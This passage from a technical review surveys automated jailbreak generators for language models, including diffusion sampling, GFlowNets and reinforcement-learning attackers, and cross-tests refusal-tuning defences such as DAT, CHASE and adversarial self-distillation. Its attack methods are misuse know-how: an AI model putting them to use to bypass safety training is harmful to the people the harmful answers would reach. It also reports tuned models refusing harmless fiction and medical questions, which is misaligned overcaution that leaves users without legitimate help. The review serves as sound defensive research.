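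Diffusion sampling did much better than the paraphrasing models with the same number of prompts, so trying many rewordings doesn't fully explain its success. But this comparison doesn't rule out drift from the original request, because the paraphrasing models had to preserve the request and the diffusion model didn't. The low figures for MixAT also fit its training on paraphrases, which seems to protect it better against new paraphrases than against prompts inferred from an answer.

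Lüdke and colleagues also repeated the comparison using the HarmBench judge. Diffusion sampling had ASRs of 82% on LAT, 91% on circuit breakers and 45% on MixAT, while Best-of-N had 3%, 85% and 1%. On requests from HarmBench, with the original judge, diffusion sampling reached 89.5%, 87% and 68.5%, while Best-of-N reached 0%, 73.5% and 1%. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on one judge or one set of requests, though diffusion sampling's advantage on circuit breakers is much less certain.

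The human check by Limbach and colleagues is the strongest reason for doubt. In a run with 128 attempts per request, the judge flagged 65 answers from the circuit-breaker model at the stricter threshold, for an attack success rate of 37%. One of the researchers labelled all 65 by comparing each answer with the original request, without knowing which attack or defence had produced it. By these labels, only 12% of the requests had a harmful answer.

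The 12% leaves out any harmful answers that scored below the threshold, and 2,000 attempts would probably have succeeded on more requests. Even so, the 12% suggests that the reported 100% greatly overstates how badly circuit breakers failed. Limbach and colleagues did not label answers from the LAT model or test MixAT, so nobody knows how far the 98% and 88% would fall under the same check.

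## Does tuning on one learned attacker protect against another?

A defender can train an attack generator, sample prompts from it and teach the target model to refuse them. Whether this protects against a different generator depends largely on how many kinds of prompt the first one writes, and generators trained in the usual way write very few.

### Why maximising reward narrows an attacker

Suppose an attacker can write only two prompts, A and B, and the judge gives the target's answers a harm score of 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B. In the simplest form of mode collapse, the attacker always writes A because that gives it the highest average score, even though B exposes a weakness nearly as serious.

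The penalty for moving away from the starting model g₀ should keep the attacker from writing the same prompt almost every time, but a weak penalty gives little protection. With a penalty of strength λ, the best possible attacker writes each prompt x with probability proportional to g₀(x)·exp(s/λ), where s is the prompt's average score. Suppose the starting model writes prompts A and B equally often, and A scores 0.1 higher. At λ = 0.1, the best attacker writes A 73% of the time and B 27%. At λ = 0.01, it writes A more than 99.99% of the time.

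Training can also miss the best distribution. Standard reinforcement learning methods train the attacker on prompts it currently writes. If A becomes more common early on, most of the later training uses A, and B can disappear before the attacker has learned much from it.

In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. About 92% of its 1,024 prompts succeeded, but when the researchers grouped similar prompts, they counted only three distinct successful attacks.

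The narrowing can take a while to appear. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) rewarded a 14-billion-parameter attacker only for success and measured the average distance between its prompts for the same request. In two of three runs, this distance first rose to 141% and 166% of its original value. After 24 updates, it had fallen to between 61% and 63% of that value in all three runs, while the attacker's first-attempt success rate against the original target had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. Tava tested no other reward, so the experiment can't show how much of the narrowing came from rewarding only success.

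### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. Lee and colleagues define the reward as

R(x) = exp((1/β) · E[log s(x, y)]) · g₀(x)^(1/γ).

The first factor is large when the judge scores the target's answers as harmful. The second is large when the starting model considers the prompt natural. The constants β and γ set how sharply the reward distinguishes good prompts from slightly worse ones. To train the generator g, Lee and colleagues minimise the trajectory balance loss,

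L(x) = (log Z + log g(x) − log R(x))².

Z is a number that the model learns alongside g, and it should approach the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. The loss is zero for every prompt when g(x) = R(x)/Z.

In the example, let β be 0.1 and let A and B be equally natural, so the second factor cancels out. The rewards are then 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349 and 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, and Z should be their sum, 0.456. Once trained, the generator writes A 76% of the time and B 24%. If it writes A 95% of the time during training, the loss is about 0.05 for A but 2.4 for B. Training on B therefore raises its probability sharply, even though B has the lower reward.

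This works only if B appears in training. A generator that always writes A has zero loss on A if its estimate of Z is 0.349, the value Z would have if B did not exist. Lee and colleagues reduce the risk of missing B by also training on stored prompts from earlier in the run. The stored prompts may matter more than the objective. Lee and colleagues note that, for text, a GFlowNet is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning that rewards randomness, and the best distribution under the ordinary penalty has much the same form as R(x)/Z. But PPO can't easily learn from old prompts.

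Kwon and colleagues blame errors in Z for much of the remaining collapse. Their method compares prompts in pairs, so Z cancels out:

L(x₁, x₂) = (log[g(x₁)/g(x₂)] − log[R(x₁)/R(x₂)])².

In one experiment, the standard loss led to 67 distinct successful attacks and the paired loss to 108. Two simpler ways of avoiding Z did about as well, with 106 and 110, so removing Z seems to matter more than the pairing. But pairing also allows training to ignore pairs with nearly equal rewards, where the difference is probably noise, which raised the count to 121.

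β is still hard to choose. At β = 0.01, the rewards of A and B differ by a factor of about 130,000, so even a perfect GFlowNet would almost never write B. At β = 1, the generator writes A and B almost equally often, but it also writes many prompts that rarely work. When Lee and colleagues varied β, the prompts became either less varied or less successful.

Their second stage makes the choice less important. It refits a fresh copy of the starting model to saved prompts, giving equal weight to every prompt that is harmful and natural enough, even if their rewards differ. For one target, the first stage took about 42 hours and the refit took two. On Gemma-2b-it, a small safety-trained model from Google, the refit raised the share of successful prompts from 12% to 85%.

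Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, repeated the two stages with newer models. Against Gemma 3 4B, 8% of prompts succeeded when the attacker had only learned from example attacks, and 79% succeeded after both stages. They also trained attackers with rewards from two judges, Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard. In English, the attacker trained with Llama Guard was less successful but more varied than the other, while in Turkish it was the other way round. The prompts an attacker learns to write therefore depend on the judge as well as the target.

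### The first full cross-test

Lee and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning a model on prompts from one attack method could protect it against the others. They took 1,024 prompts from each of six methods and had Gemma-2b-it write a refusal to each prompt. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set and attacked every copy with all six methods.

One method showed a language model a few harmful prompts and asked for more, and another fine-tuned a model on a collection of harmful prompts. The other four used rewards: REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning; PPO with a bonus for novelty; a GFlowNet; and a GFlowNet with the refit. The table gives the share of single prompts that succeeded.

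| Prompts used for tuning | REINFORCE | Prompting with examples | GFlowNet | GFlowNet with refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 18.3% | 11.6% | 85.2% |
| Fine-tuned on a collection | 0% | 18.5% | 11.9% | 92.3% |
| Prompting with examples | 0% | 15.2% | 10.8% | 82.5% |
| REINFORCE | 0% | 17.2% | 11.1% | 81.1% |
| GFlowNet | 0% | 17.7% | 11.1% | 88.1% |
| GFlowNet with refit | 0% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 3.8% |

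The table omits PPO as an attack because it never succeeded. It also omits the model tuned on PPO's prompts. That model failed on 85% of the refitted GFlowNet's prompts, but some of its published figures exactly match the untuned model's, including the standard deviations, which suggests a copying error.

Only the model tuned on prompts from the refitted GFlowNet withstood that attacker. The others were about as vulnerable to it as the untuned model. But two of them, the models tuned on GFlowNet prompts and on prompting with examples, also remained almost as vulnerable as before to the attacker they had trained on. Tuning on GFlowNet prompts, for example, lowered the GFlowNet's own success rate only from 11.6% to 11.1%. The failures of these two models are therefore weak evidence about whether protection carries over between attackers. They more likely failed because the target already refused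 most of their training prompts. Only about 120 of the GFlowNet's 1,024 prompts would have worked on the untuned model, compared with about 870 from the refitted version.

REINFORCE provides better evidence that variety matters. About 1,000 of its prompts worked, but they were almost identical. Prompting with examples, an attack that neither defence had trained on, gives the fairest comparison. It succeeded with 17.2% of prompts against the model tuned on REINFORCE and 1.7% against the model tuned on the refitted GFlowNet.

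The lack of variety also explains why REINFORCE transferred badly. Its prompts had a success rate of 98% on Gemma-2b-it, 0% on nine of ten other models, and 91% on the tenth, Mistral 7B. The refitted GFlowNet's success rate on the same ten models ranged from 23% to 77%. An attacker that keeps writing nearly the same prompt will succeed almost every time or almost never on a given model. The column of zeros in the table is therefore weak evidence for the defences, since any tuning that changed the answer to that one prompt would have produced it.

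### Restarting the attacker in rounds

Even a GFlowNet tends to keep exploiting the weaknesses it finds first. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found that one trained by Lee and colleagues' method wrote differently worded prompts that nearly all sought private information about people. To counter this, they periodically fine-tune the target during training to refuse the prompts collected so far. Those prompts then earn less reward, so others become better choices. They also replace the attacker with a fresh copy before each new round, because the old one still tends to produce the earlier prompts.

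The researchers retune the target four times this way, which adds about 6% to the training time. At the end, they refit an attacker to the prompts from all the rounds and tune the target on 1,024 of its prompts.

Tava's experiment suggests that retuning the target does not always keep the attacker's prompts varied. Tava updated the target after every second attacker update but never restarted the attacker, and the prompts still became less varied. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show that restarting the attacker explains their different results.

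Yun and colleagues tested four targets with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They report the defence rate, the share of single prompts that did not produce a harmful answer. The average over all targets and six attackers was 39.6% without tuning, 91.0% after tuning on GFlowNet prompts and 99.7% after tuning on prompts from the version with rounds. Two of the six attackers raise these averages, because even the untuned models blocked about 98% of their prompts. The next table gives the defence rates against the other four.

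| Prompts used for tuning | REINFORCE | PPO with novelty | GFlowNet | GFlowNet with rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 18.5% | 3.5% | 11.3% |
| REINFORCE | 100.0% | 83.0% | 62.9% | 45.0% |
| PPO with novelty | 86.6% | 100.0% | 60.8% | 51.5% |
| GFlowNet | 93.4% | 83.6% | 97.9% | 71.9% |
| GFlowNet with rounds | 100.0% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.6% |

In this study, tuning on one attacker gave substantial protection against the others, even when the attacker was narrow. Tuning on REINFORCE prompts raised the defence rate against the GFlowNet from 3.5% to 62.9%, whereas in Lee and colleagues' test it made almost no difference. The two studies used different attackers and targets, and neither explains the discrepancy. In both, tuning on prompts from a varied attacker protects well against a narrow one, but the reverse leaves large gaps.

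The best-known result from this study is for one target, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. After tuning on GFlowNet prompts, it still gave harmful answers to 31.28% of the prompts from the version with rounds. When tuned on those prompts instead, it gave harmful answers to only 0.07% of the GFlowNet prompts. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Active Attacks* presents this as a gain of more than 400 times, from 0.07% to 31.28%. But the two figures come from different attacks on differently tuned models, so they are not a before-and-after comparison.

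The ratio is also unstable because the smaller rate is close to zero. On Gemma 3 4B, the corresponding rates were 26.2% and 0.65%, a ratio of 40, and on Llama 3.2 3B the smaller rate was zero. The 31.28% rate had a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points across the three training runs. The consistent direction of the difference across all four targets is better evidence than its size.

Yun and colleagues also tuned nine other models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on the prompts they had collected against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Average defence rates were between 97.5% and 99.4% after tuning on prompts from the version with rounds, and between 62% and 99.7% after tuning on GFlowNet prompts. A defender may therefore be able to find training prompts with less compute by using a small model. But the test attacks also came from attackers trained against the small model, so this experiment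 doesn't show how well the larger models would resist an attacker trained against them.

Kwon and colleagues' cross-test includes two attackers that work differently from the GFlowNets. Jailbreak-R1 is an 8-billion-parameter model trained to attack many targets, and Rainbow Teaming rewrites prompts to fill a grid of topics and styles. Tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on prompts from the improved GFlowNet cut the success rate of single prompts from 7.4% to 0.6% for Jailbreak-R1 and from 66% to 0.2% for Rainbow Teaming. The improved GFlowNet still succeeded with 56% of its prompts after the model was tuned on Jailbreak-R1's prompts, 83% after tuning on Rainbow Teaming's, and 23% after tuning on the ordinary GFlowNet's.

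### What these attackers have in common

Apart from Jailbreak-R1 and Rainbow Teaming, the attackers in these cross-tests are similar to one another. Lee and colleagues trained all of theirs from GPT-2, starting with the same 3,003 harmful prompts, and their example-based attack drew on the same collections. Yun and colleagues followed a similar procedure with a small Qwen model. Most of the resulting prompts are single sentences that openly ask for something harmful. A model that withstands another such attacker is therefore mostly withstanding new requests in a familiar style, and defences trained on fixed prompts also do best against such requests.

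In the main cross-tests of both studies, the judge that supplied the reward also scored the results. If that judge misses some kind of harmful answer, the attackers aren't rewarded for eliciting it, the tuning doesn't cover it, and the test doesn't count it. A judge can also score harmless answers as harmful. When Lee and colleagues trained an attacker with an older hate-speech classifier, the classifier gave scores as high as 0.96 to plain refusals, so the attacker learned to write prompts that did not work. They switched to Llama Guard for their safety-trained targets, but Llama Guard makes mistakes too. One prompt that Yun and colleagues print as a successful attack is an ordinary medical question about treating tetanus. A target tuned on such prompts could learn to refuse harmless medical questions, which would raise its defence rate.

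A model that refused everything would have a defence rate of 100%. To check that tuning had not damaged their models, both studies ran the same six standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning and found little change. On MMLU, for example, Gemma-2b-it went from 36.1% to 35.8% and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 43.2% to 43.6%. But five of the six are multiple-choice tests, which researchers commonly score by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the options. A model can then do well without writing an answer, so these tests may not detect a tendency to refuse. The sixth is a set of maths problems, and Gemma-2b-it solved fewer than 1% of them even before tuning.

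Neither study tested for over-refusal, and both tuned their targets on refusals without mixing in answers to harmless requests. Over-refusal is a real risk, since after ordinary fine-tuning in the AttentionSwitch experiments, models no longer answered most harmless requests. In favour of Lee and colleagues' result, models given the other defences were trained on just as many refusals and still answered most of the refitted GFlowNet's prompts, so refusal tuning alone did not make the model refuse everything. It is still unknown how many harmless requests the model with the successful defence refuses.

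Tava's study did not test the tuned target against other attackers. It did measure refusals of harmless prompts, which rose by at most 3.6 percentage points after 12 rounds of target training. Some of the training examples rewarded the target for answering harmless requests.

The defence rates are also per prompt. The studies have no ASR per request because these attackers choose their own harmful requests. Jailbreak-R1 still succeeded with 0.6% of its prompts against Kwon and colleagues' best defence, or about one harmful answer in every 180 attempts.

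### Training on rewritten requests

In *CHASE* (June 2026), Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues tested whether tuning on a learned attacker's prompts protects against less similar attacks, and also measured over-refusal. They trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker to rewrite harmful requests so that Llama 3.1 8B would answer them. They gave it no examples of jailbreaks, so it had to find effective rewrites by trial and error.

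The reward is the product of two scores between 0 and 1. The first measures how specific and convincing the answer is, and is zero for a refusal. The second measures how well the answer fulfils the original request. Suppose the attacker makes a request so mild that the target answers in detail, but the answer barely serves the original purpose. If the first score is 0.9 and the second is 0.1, the reward is only 0.09, whereas averaging the scores would give 0.5. The attacker therefore gains little by turning harmful requests into harmless ones.

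The researchers trained the target in two stages, starting with reinforcement learning on about 800 plain harmful requests and 800 successful rewrites. They rewarded refusals, especially those that gave a reason and offered a safe alternative. This raised the refusal rate on the rewrites from 0% to 48%. They then sampled many answers to each rewrite and fine-tuned the target on the best refusal. Where the target never refused, another model wrote the refusal. The final training set contained equal parts of refusals to rewrites, refusals to plain requests and helpful answers to harmless requests.

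The test used five attacks that this training had not used: PAIR, AutoDAN, TAP (an extension of PAIR that explores several revisions at once), PAP (which applies persuasion techniques) and translation into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy of the target in the same two stages, but with prompts from PAIR instead of the learned attacker's rewrites. The table shows the StrongREJECT score, from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing harmful answer, averaged over two sets of 100 requests.

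| Attack | Before training | Trained on PAIR prompts | Trained on learned rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Training on the learned rewrites lowered the mean score by 43.2%, compared with 28.6% for training on PAIR prompts. These figures understate the difference because the mean includes PAIR attacks, which only the second model was trained on. Over the other four attacks, the reductions are about 51% for the model trained on learned rewrites and 9% for the model trained on PAIR prompts.

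The comparison shows that the choice of training attack matters a great deal, even when the rest of the training is the same. It involves only one attack of each kind, so it can't show that learned attackers are better sources of training prompts in general. None of the five test attacks was written by a model trained to attack, so the result concerns transfer from a learned attacker to other methods. The test requests came from JailbreakBench and BeaverTails, and they may have been less new than the attacks. One appendix includes JailbreakBench in the attacker's training data, although another mentions only BeaverTails. JailbreakBench has only 100 harmful requests, and the test used 100.

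Two further rounds, each with a retrained attacker and target, increased the reduction to 66.1% and then 76.0%. PAIR remained the most effective attack, with scores of 0.22 and 0.28 on the two sets of requests after the third round. PAIR adapts to the target's refusals, while the training prompts were all single attempts.

How often the model refused harmless prompts after one round depended heavily on the test. It refused none of 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public collection, but its training set had included answers to other Alpaca instructions. It answered only 44.4% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, which superficially resemble dangerous ones, and refused 99% of XSTest's unsafe prompts.

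The model refused harmless questions most often when they involved fiction or role play. It answered 76% of harmless questions about definitions and 68% of those about historical events, but only 16% of those about the private details of fictional characters and 8% of those set in a safe context such as a game or a story. Its general usefulness also declined. On MT-Bench, which rates answers to varied tasks out of ten, its score fell from 7.42 to 5.50, with the largest losses in maths, science and the humanities.

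Markasserithodi and colleagues consider these refusals an acceptable trade-off, because most jailbreaks that people share online use some form of pretence. Their attacker discovered fictional framings by itself, and the target learned to refuse them. Part of the protection may therefore come from recognising fiction instead of harm, much as some defences against prompt injection react to the position of an instruction. The model trained on PAIR prompts was not tested for over-refusal, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the two models reflects a greater readiness to refuse. Even though the target refused so much harmless fiction, a set of hand-written role-play jailbreaks still succeeded on 27.8% of requests.

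## Does training on diffusion-sampled prompts close the gap?

Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), which Hu and colleagues published in February 2026, uses a diffusion language model to write the training prompts. DAT reduced the attack success rate of new diffusion-sampled prompts to 32% on Llama 3 8B and 14% on Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 77% and 75% for the best earlier defence. Hu and colleagues did not test DAT against any other learned generator, so these results show much less about prompts from other sources.

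### The training objective

Training starts with a list of harmful answers. For each one, the diffusion model generates 1,000 prompts that could have led to it, and the defender keeps the 16 that make the answer most probable under the target model. The rest of the method follows continuous adversarial training (CAT), using a gradient search to shift the embeddings of each kept prompt so that the harmful answer becomes more likely.

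The harmful answer for the chatbot that must not name the murderer is that the gardener did it. The diffusion model might supply questions about the arrest, the will or the last chapter, and the defender would keep the 16 that most often get the chatbot to name the gardener. The chatbot then learns to decline those questions, even when their embeddings are shifted, while still answering questions about publication dates.

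With simplified symbols, the objective is to

minimise E[a·T(x + δ) + b·A(x + δ, y)] + c·K(θ, θ₀).

The average E runs over the harmful answers y and the prompts x kept for each, and δ is the shift that the search finds. The constants a, b and c set the weight of each term:

- **T, the "toward" term**, is the negative log of the probability that the model refuses. If that probability rises from 50% to 99%, T falls from 0.69 to 0.01.
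- **A, the "away" term**, grows as the harmful answer y becomes more probable.
- **K, the KL term**, measures how far the trained model's answers to ordinary prompts have moved from those of the original model, whose weights are θ₀. Without it, the model could satisfy the other two terms by refusing everything.

On Llama, the weights are 0.5 for T, 0.5 for A and 0.45 for K. On Qwen, they are 0.7 for T, 0.3 for A and 0.25 for K. Half of the training data is ordinary material for the KL term.

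DAT is still a fixed-prompt defence, because the defender draws and selects the prompts before training. During training, only the shifts adapt to the changing model.

### Results on Llama and Qwen

Hu and colleagues tested each model with 1,024 diffusion-sampled prompts per request, 1,000 scrambled versions of the request (Best-of-N), 1,000 answers to the unchanged request, GCG, and 20 attempts by PAIR. They again judged the answers with StrongREJECT, using a threshold of 0.5. In the last column, a request counts as broken if any of the five attacks succeeded.

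| Model and defence | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Unchanged request | Diffusion sampling | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no added defence | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts, no shifts | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
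| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no added defence | 92% | 45% | 98% | 27% | 99% | 100% |
| CAT | 9% | 14% | 11% | 0% | 92% | 93% |
| MixAT | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 14% | 18% |

Almost all of DAT's advantage over MixAT is against the diffusion-sampling attack. On Qwen, the two defences are within two percentage points of each other against every other attack. On Llama, MixAT does slightly better than DAT against GCG and PAIR.

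The repeated-draw formula gives a rough estimate of how many more prompts an attacker needs against DAT. If every request were equally hard, DAT's ASR of 32% after 1,024 prompts on Llama would mean that about one prompt in 2,700 succeeds, compared with one in 700 against MixAT. The attacker would need almost four times as many prompts to reach the same ASR against DAT. On Qwen, the attacker would need about nine times as many.

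Extra prompts take little time to produce. In the timing tests in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, LLaDA 8B took about 0.8 seconds to write a 64-token prompt on one A100 GPU. At that speed, producing four times the original number of prompts would take just under an hour per request. But some requests are much harder than others, and an attacker might never reach MixAT's 77% on a model trained with DAT. Hu and colleagues report the ASR for only one number of prompts, so it is unclear how quickly it would rise with more.

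The exact percentages are uncertain because, for diffusion-sampled prompts, the target always produced its most probable next word, so each prompt had only one possible answer. An attacker who samples the target's words at random, or who resubmits promising prompts, would probably break more requests.

The judge's errors may bias the comparison the other way, against DAT. The diffusion attack's success rate against circuit breakers fell sharply when humans labeled the answers, and nobody has published such a check for DAT. When a model resists most prompts, each counted success usually rests on fewer flagged answers, so correcting the judge's errors might reduce DAT's ASR by a larger proportion than MixAT's.

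### What the ablations show

The first ablation trained Llama on the diffusion-sampled prompts without shifting their embeddings, to test what the shift contributes. The resulting model did at least as well as DAT against new diffusion-sampled prompts, though the difference may be chance. However, it failed against Best-of-N. CAT withstood Best-of-N but failed against diffusion-sampled prompts. DAT's low ASR over all attacks therefore depends on both the diffusion-sampled prompts and the embedding shifts.

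The same ablation is the best evidence that training on diffusion-sampled prompts also protects against attacks that weren't used to generate them. Without any embedding shifts, this training cut the ASR from 39% to 20% for GCG, from 30% to 13% for PAIR, and from 33% to 4% for repeatedly sampling answers to the unchanged request. The PAIR result matches CAT's.

The second ablation varied the number of prompts kept for each harmful behaviour. Increasing it from 1 to 16 lowered the ASR under diffusion sampling from 54% to 22% on Llama, while the share of harmless test prompts that the model answered stayed at around 40%. Hu and colleagues present this as evidence for their fidelity theorem, which limits the difference between a model's risk on the diffusion model's prompts and its risk on real language. But the test prompts were diffusion-sampled too, and sixteen prompts represent the diffusion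 model's output better than one does, however much that output differs from real language. The experiment shows that training on more diffusion-sampled prompts helps against diffusion-sampled attacks, but it doesn't measure the distance in the theorem between the diffusion model's output and real language.

The third ablation compared training on the 16 most effective of the 1,000 prompts for each behaviour with training on the 16 least effective. Robustness (100% minus the ASR under diffusion sampling) was 78% with the most effective prompts and 39% with the least effective. A single effective prompt per behaviour gave 46%, which is higher than the result for the 16 least effective prompts.

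Hu and colleagues conclude that the training prompts must be data-specific, not just effective on one model. But they selected prompts by how probable the harmful answer was under the target model, which would favour a prompt that exploits a quirk of that model just as much as a data-specific one. A simpler explanation is that training a model to refuse prompts it already refuses changes little, as with the weak GFlowNet prompts in Lee and colleagues' cross-test.

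With the 16 most effective prompts, the ASR under diffusion sampling is 22% in these ablations but 32% in the main table, even though Hu and colleagues describe the prompt selection as the same. The ablation models answered only around 40% of harmless test prompts, compared with 46%, and the researchers adjusted them to answer equal shares when comparing effective and ineffective prompts. Their greater readiness to refuse probably explains part of the ten-point difference. The 22% is therefore not comparable with the 77% for MixAT in the table.

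### The same generator in training and testing

LLaDA 8B is the only diffusion model that Hu and colleagues list, so it appears to have generated both the training prompts and the test attacks. The test prompts were newly sampled, which rules out simple memorisation of the training strings. But they came from the same distribution as the prompts used in DAT training, where a defence should do best.

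PAIR is the only other test attack that has a language model write natural text. It used Gemma 3 12B, which was not trained as an attacker, and was limited to 20 attempts per request. PAIR did far better in later tests with 512 attempts, so its success rates of 8% and 0% against DAT are weak evidence that DAT resists reworded requests in general. Hu and colleagues also did not run the past-tense and translation attacks they use to motivate the method.

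Their explanation for MixAT's failure is that it trains on model-specific attacks such as GCG. This is only partly right, because MixAT also trains on natural text, in the form of paraphrases that use persuasion techniques. Another possible explanation is that natural training prompts from one source do not cover natural prompts from another. If so, DAT could fail against a generator such as Jailbreak-R1, as MixAT did against LLaDA.

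*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, which shares three authors with the DAT paper, treats DAT's result as a prediction of its own theory. Training on prompts from the diffusion model, LLaDA, makes the target's answers to those prompts differ more from the answers in real language, so the attack should succeed less often. The theory gives no reason to expect protection against prompts that LLaDA rarely generates.

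That paper did not include DAT in its tests with the stronger generator LLaDA-MoE, and *All you need to break LLMs* did not test DAT either. Testing DAT against LLaDA-MoE would show how well it protects against a close relative of the generator used in training, and testing it against Jailbreak-R1 would show how well it protects against a different kind of attacker.

The bug in the original diffusion-attack code may also have affected DAT's prompts, since Limbach and colleagues reported it four months after the DAT paper came out. If Hu and colleagues used the faulty version for both training and testing, the corrected attack would produce a somewhat different distribution of prompts from the one used in DAT's training.

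Refusing new wordings of a known harmful request is also a different challenge from refusing requests for new harms. DAT varies the prompts for each harmful answer, but the list of answers stays fixed, as it does in CAT. If a test request asks for something on that list, a refusal shows only that the model recognises a new wording. Circuit breakers transferred poorly between unrelated categories of harm, and DAT's ablations can't show whether DAT transfers better, because they vary only the number and quality of prompts per behaviour. The most informative test would hold out whole categories of harm from training.

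### The cost for harmless requests

The table shows the share of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts that each model answered, together with its accuracy on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

| Model and defence | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no added defence | 66.0% | 63.8% | 53.0% |
| CAT | 46.4% | 63.7% | 52.0% |
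| MixAT | 45.6% | 61.2% | 51.3% |
| Diffusion prompts, no shifts | 53.6% | 64.4% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 46.4% | 63.9% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no added defence | 74.8% | 78.9% | 61.9% |
| CAT | 54.4% | 78.7% | 60.7% |
| MixAT | 38.8% | 77.8% | 61.9% |
| DAT | 46.4% | 77.3% | 58.4% |

DAT reduced the number of harmless prompts answered from 165 to 116 on Llama and from 187 to 116 on Qwen. Earlier adversarial training causes a similar reduction. Circuit breakers seem to avoid it, with Llama answering 67.2% of the harmless prompts, but their training data included XSTest. DAT kept Llama's exam scores almost unchanged and lowered Qwen's slightly. The largest drop was on ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions, where Qwen's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 81.6%.

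Greater readiness to refuse doesn't explain DAT's advantage. CAT and DAT answered the same share of XSTest prompts on Llama, but diffusion sampling broke CAT on 88% of requests and DAT on 32%. On Qwen, DAT answered more harmless prompts than MixAT did and still had a far lower ASR.

A developer can reduce false refusals by giving the KL term more weight or using fewer search steps. Hu and colleagues tried a range of these settings on Llama and found that DAT resisted diffusion sampling better than CAT and MixAT at every level of XSTest compliance. But when they tuned DAT to answer nearly as many harmless prompts as the original model, it was only about as robust as the earlier methods, which diffusion sampling broke on at least 77% of requests in the main table. DAT therefore loses most of its protection if the developer won't accept more false refusals.

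XSTest, which tests how models react to alarming words, may also miss the false refusals that DAT is most likely to cause. Diffusion-sampled prompts can be milder than the original request, and a model trained to refuse them might learn to refuse harmless questions on the same subjects. A more direct check would be to have the diffusion model write prompts for harmless answers on those subjects and count how many the trained model refuses.

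### Recovery after a compliant opening

An outside group, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), has since compared DAT with its own method in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*. The paper distinguishes between refusing at the start of an answer and turning back after starting to comply. The group took 59 compliant answers from the original Qwen2.5-14B and had the DAT-trained version continue from the first few tokens of each, sampling eight continuations per answer. The DAT-trained model was much less likely to refuse or deflect the request after a compliant opening, and many of its other continuations either complied or became incoherent.

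They trace the problem to what the training objective evaluates. Let r(x, w) be the probability that the model eventually refuses prompt x after writing the opening w. It depends on every word v that could come next:

r(x, w) = Σ P(v | x, w) · r(x, w + v).

The toward term trains the model on a single refusal. The away term makes the next word of one harmful answer less probable but does not determine which word replaces it. For example, a chatbot trained not to follow "The inspector arrested" with "the gardener" may say "the man who tends the roses" instead.

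Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that two models can have the same training loss even if one always recovers from a compliant opening and the other never does. The proof assumes that a model's behaviour after one opening can change independently of its behaviour after another. Real networks share weights across all openings, so refusal training may also help after some openings that were absent from training. The proof still shows that DAT's objective does not guarantee recovery, and the DAT-trained Qwen often fails to recover in the experiment.

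An attacker can force the opening of an answer only by running the model directly or through a service that allows it. But weak recovery from a compliant opening also matters when the target samples its answers at random. A model that begins with a refusal 99.9% of the time has a 63% chance of beginning at least one of 1,000 answers by complying, and whether that answer turns harmful depends on recovery. Hu and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each unchanged request, and only 1% or 2% of requests produced a harmful one, so weak recovery had little effect on those requests. They did not sample several answers to each diffusion-sampled prompt.

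Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD) trains a model on openings it produces under attack. A frozen copy of the model receives the original request, sometimes with an instruction to refuse it, and assigns probabilities to each possible next word at every point in the attacked model's harmful answer. The attacked model learns to match those probabilities, including where they favor turning back to a refusal. Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that, on two base models, attackers succeeded on fewer requests against ASD than against DAT, counting a request as a success if any attack worked. They also report that models trained with ASD recovered more often after every forced opening they tried. However, ASD increased over-refusal. It also generates new attacks against the current model in each round, so some of its advantage may come from the training attacks rather than from how it teaches refusal.

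Other researchers can download Qwen and Llama versions of DAT to test, but the Qwen model may not have been trained with the full method. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) warn on its page, *DAT*, that it is an ablation fine-tuned on the diffusion data alone, without adversarial training. The warning could be a mistake, because the same page describes DAT as using adversarial training and the paper reports that ablation only for Llama. Hu and colleagues describe the downloadable Llama model as the full method.

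If the warning is correct, the downloadable Qwen model isn't the one with the 14% ASR, and tests that use it, possibly including the recovery test, measure the ablation instead of DAT. Running Best-of-N on the downloadable model would be a quick check, since that attack broke the Llama ablation on 88% of requests and the full Qwen model on only 2%.

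## What happens when the attacker adapts to a finished defence?

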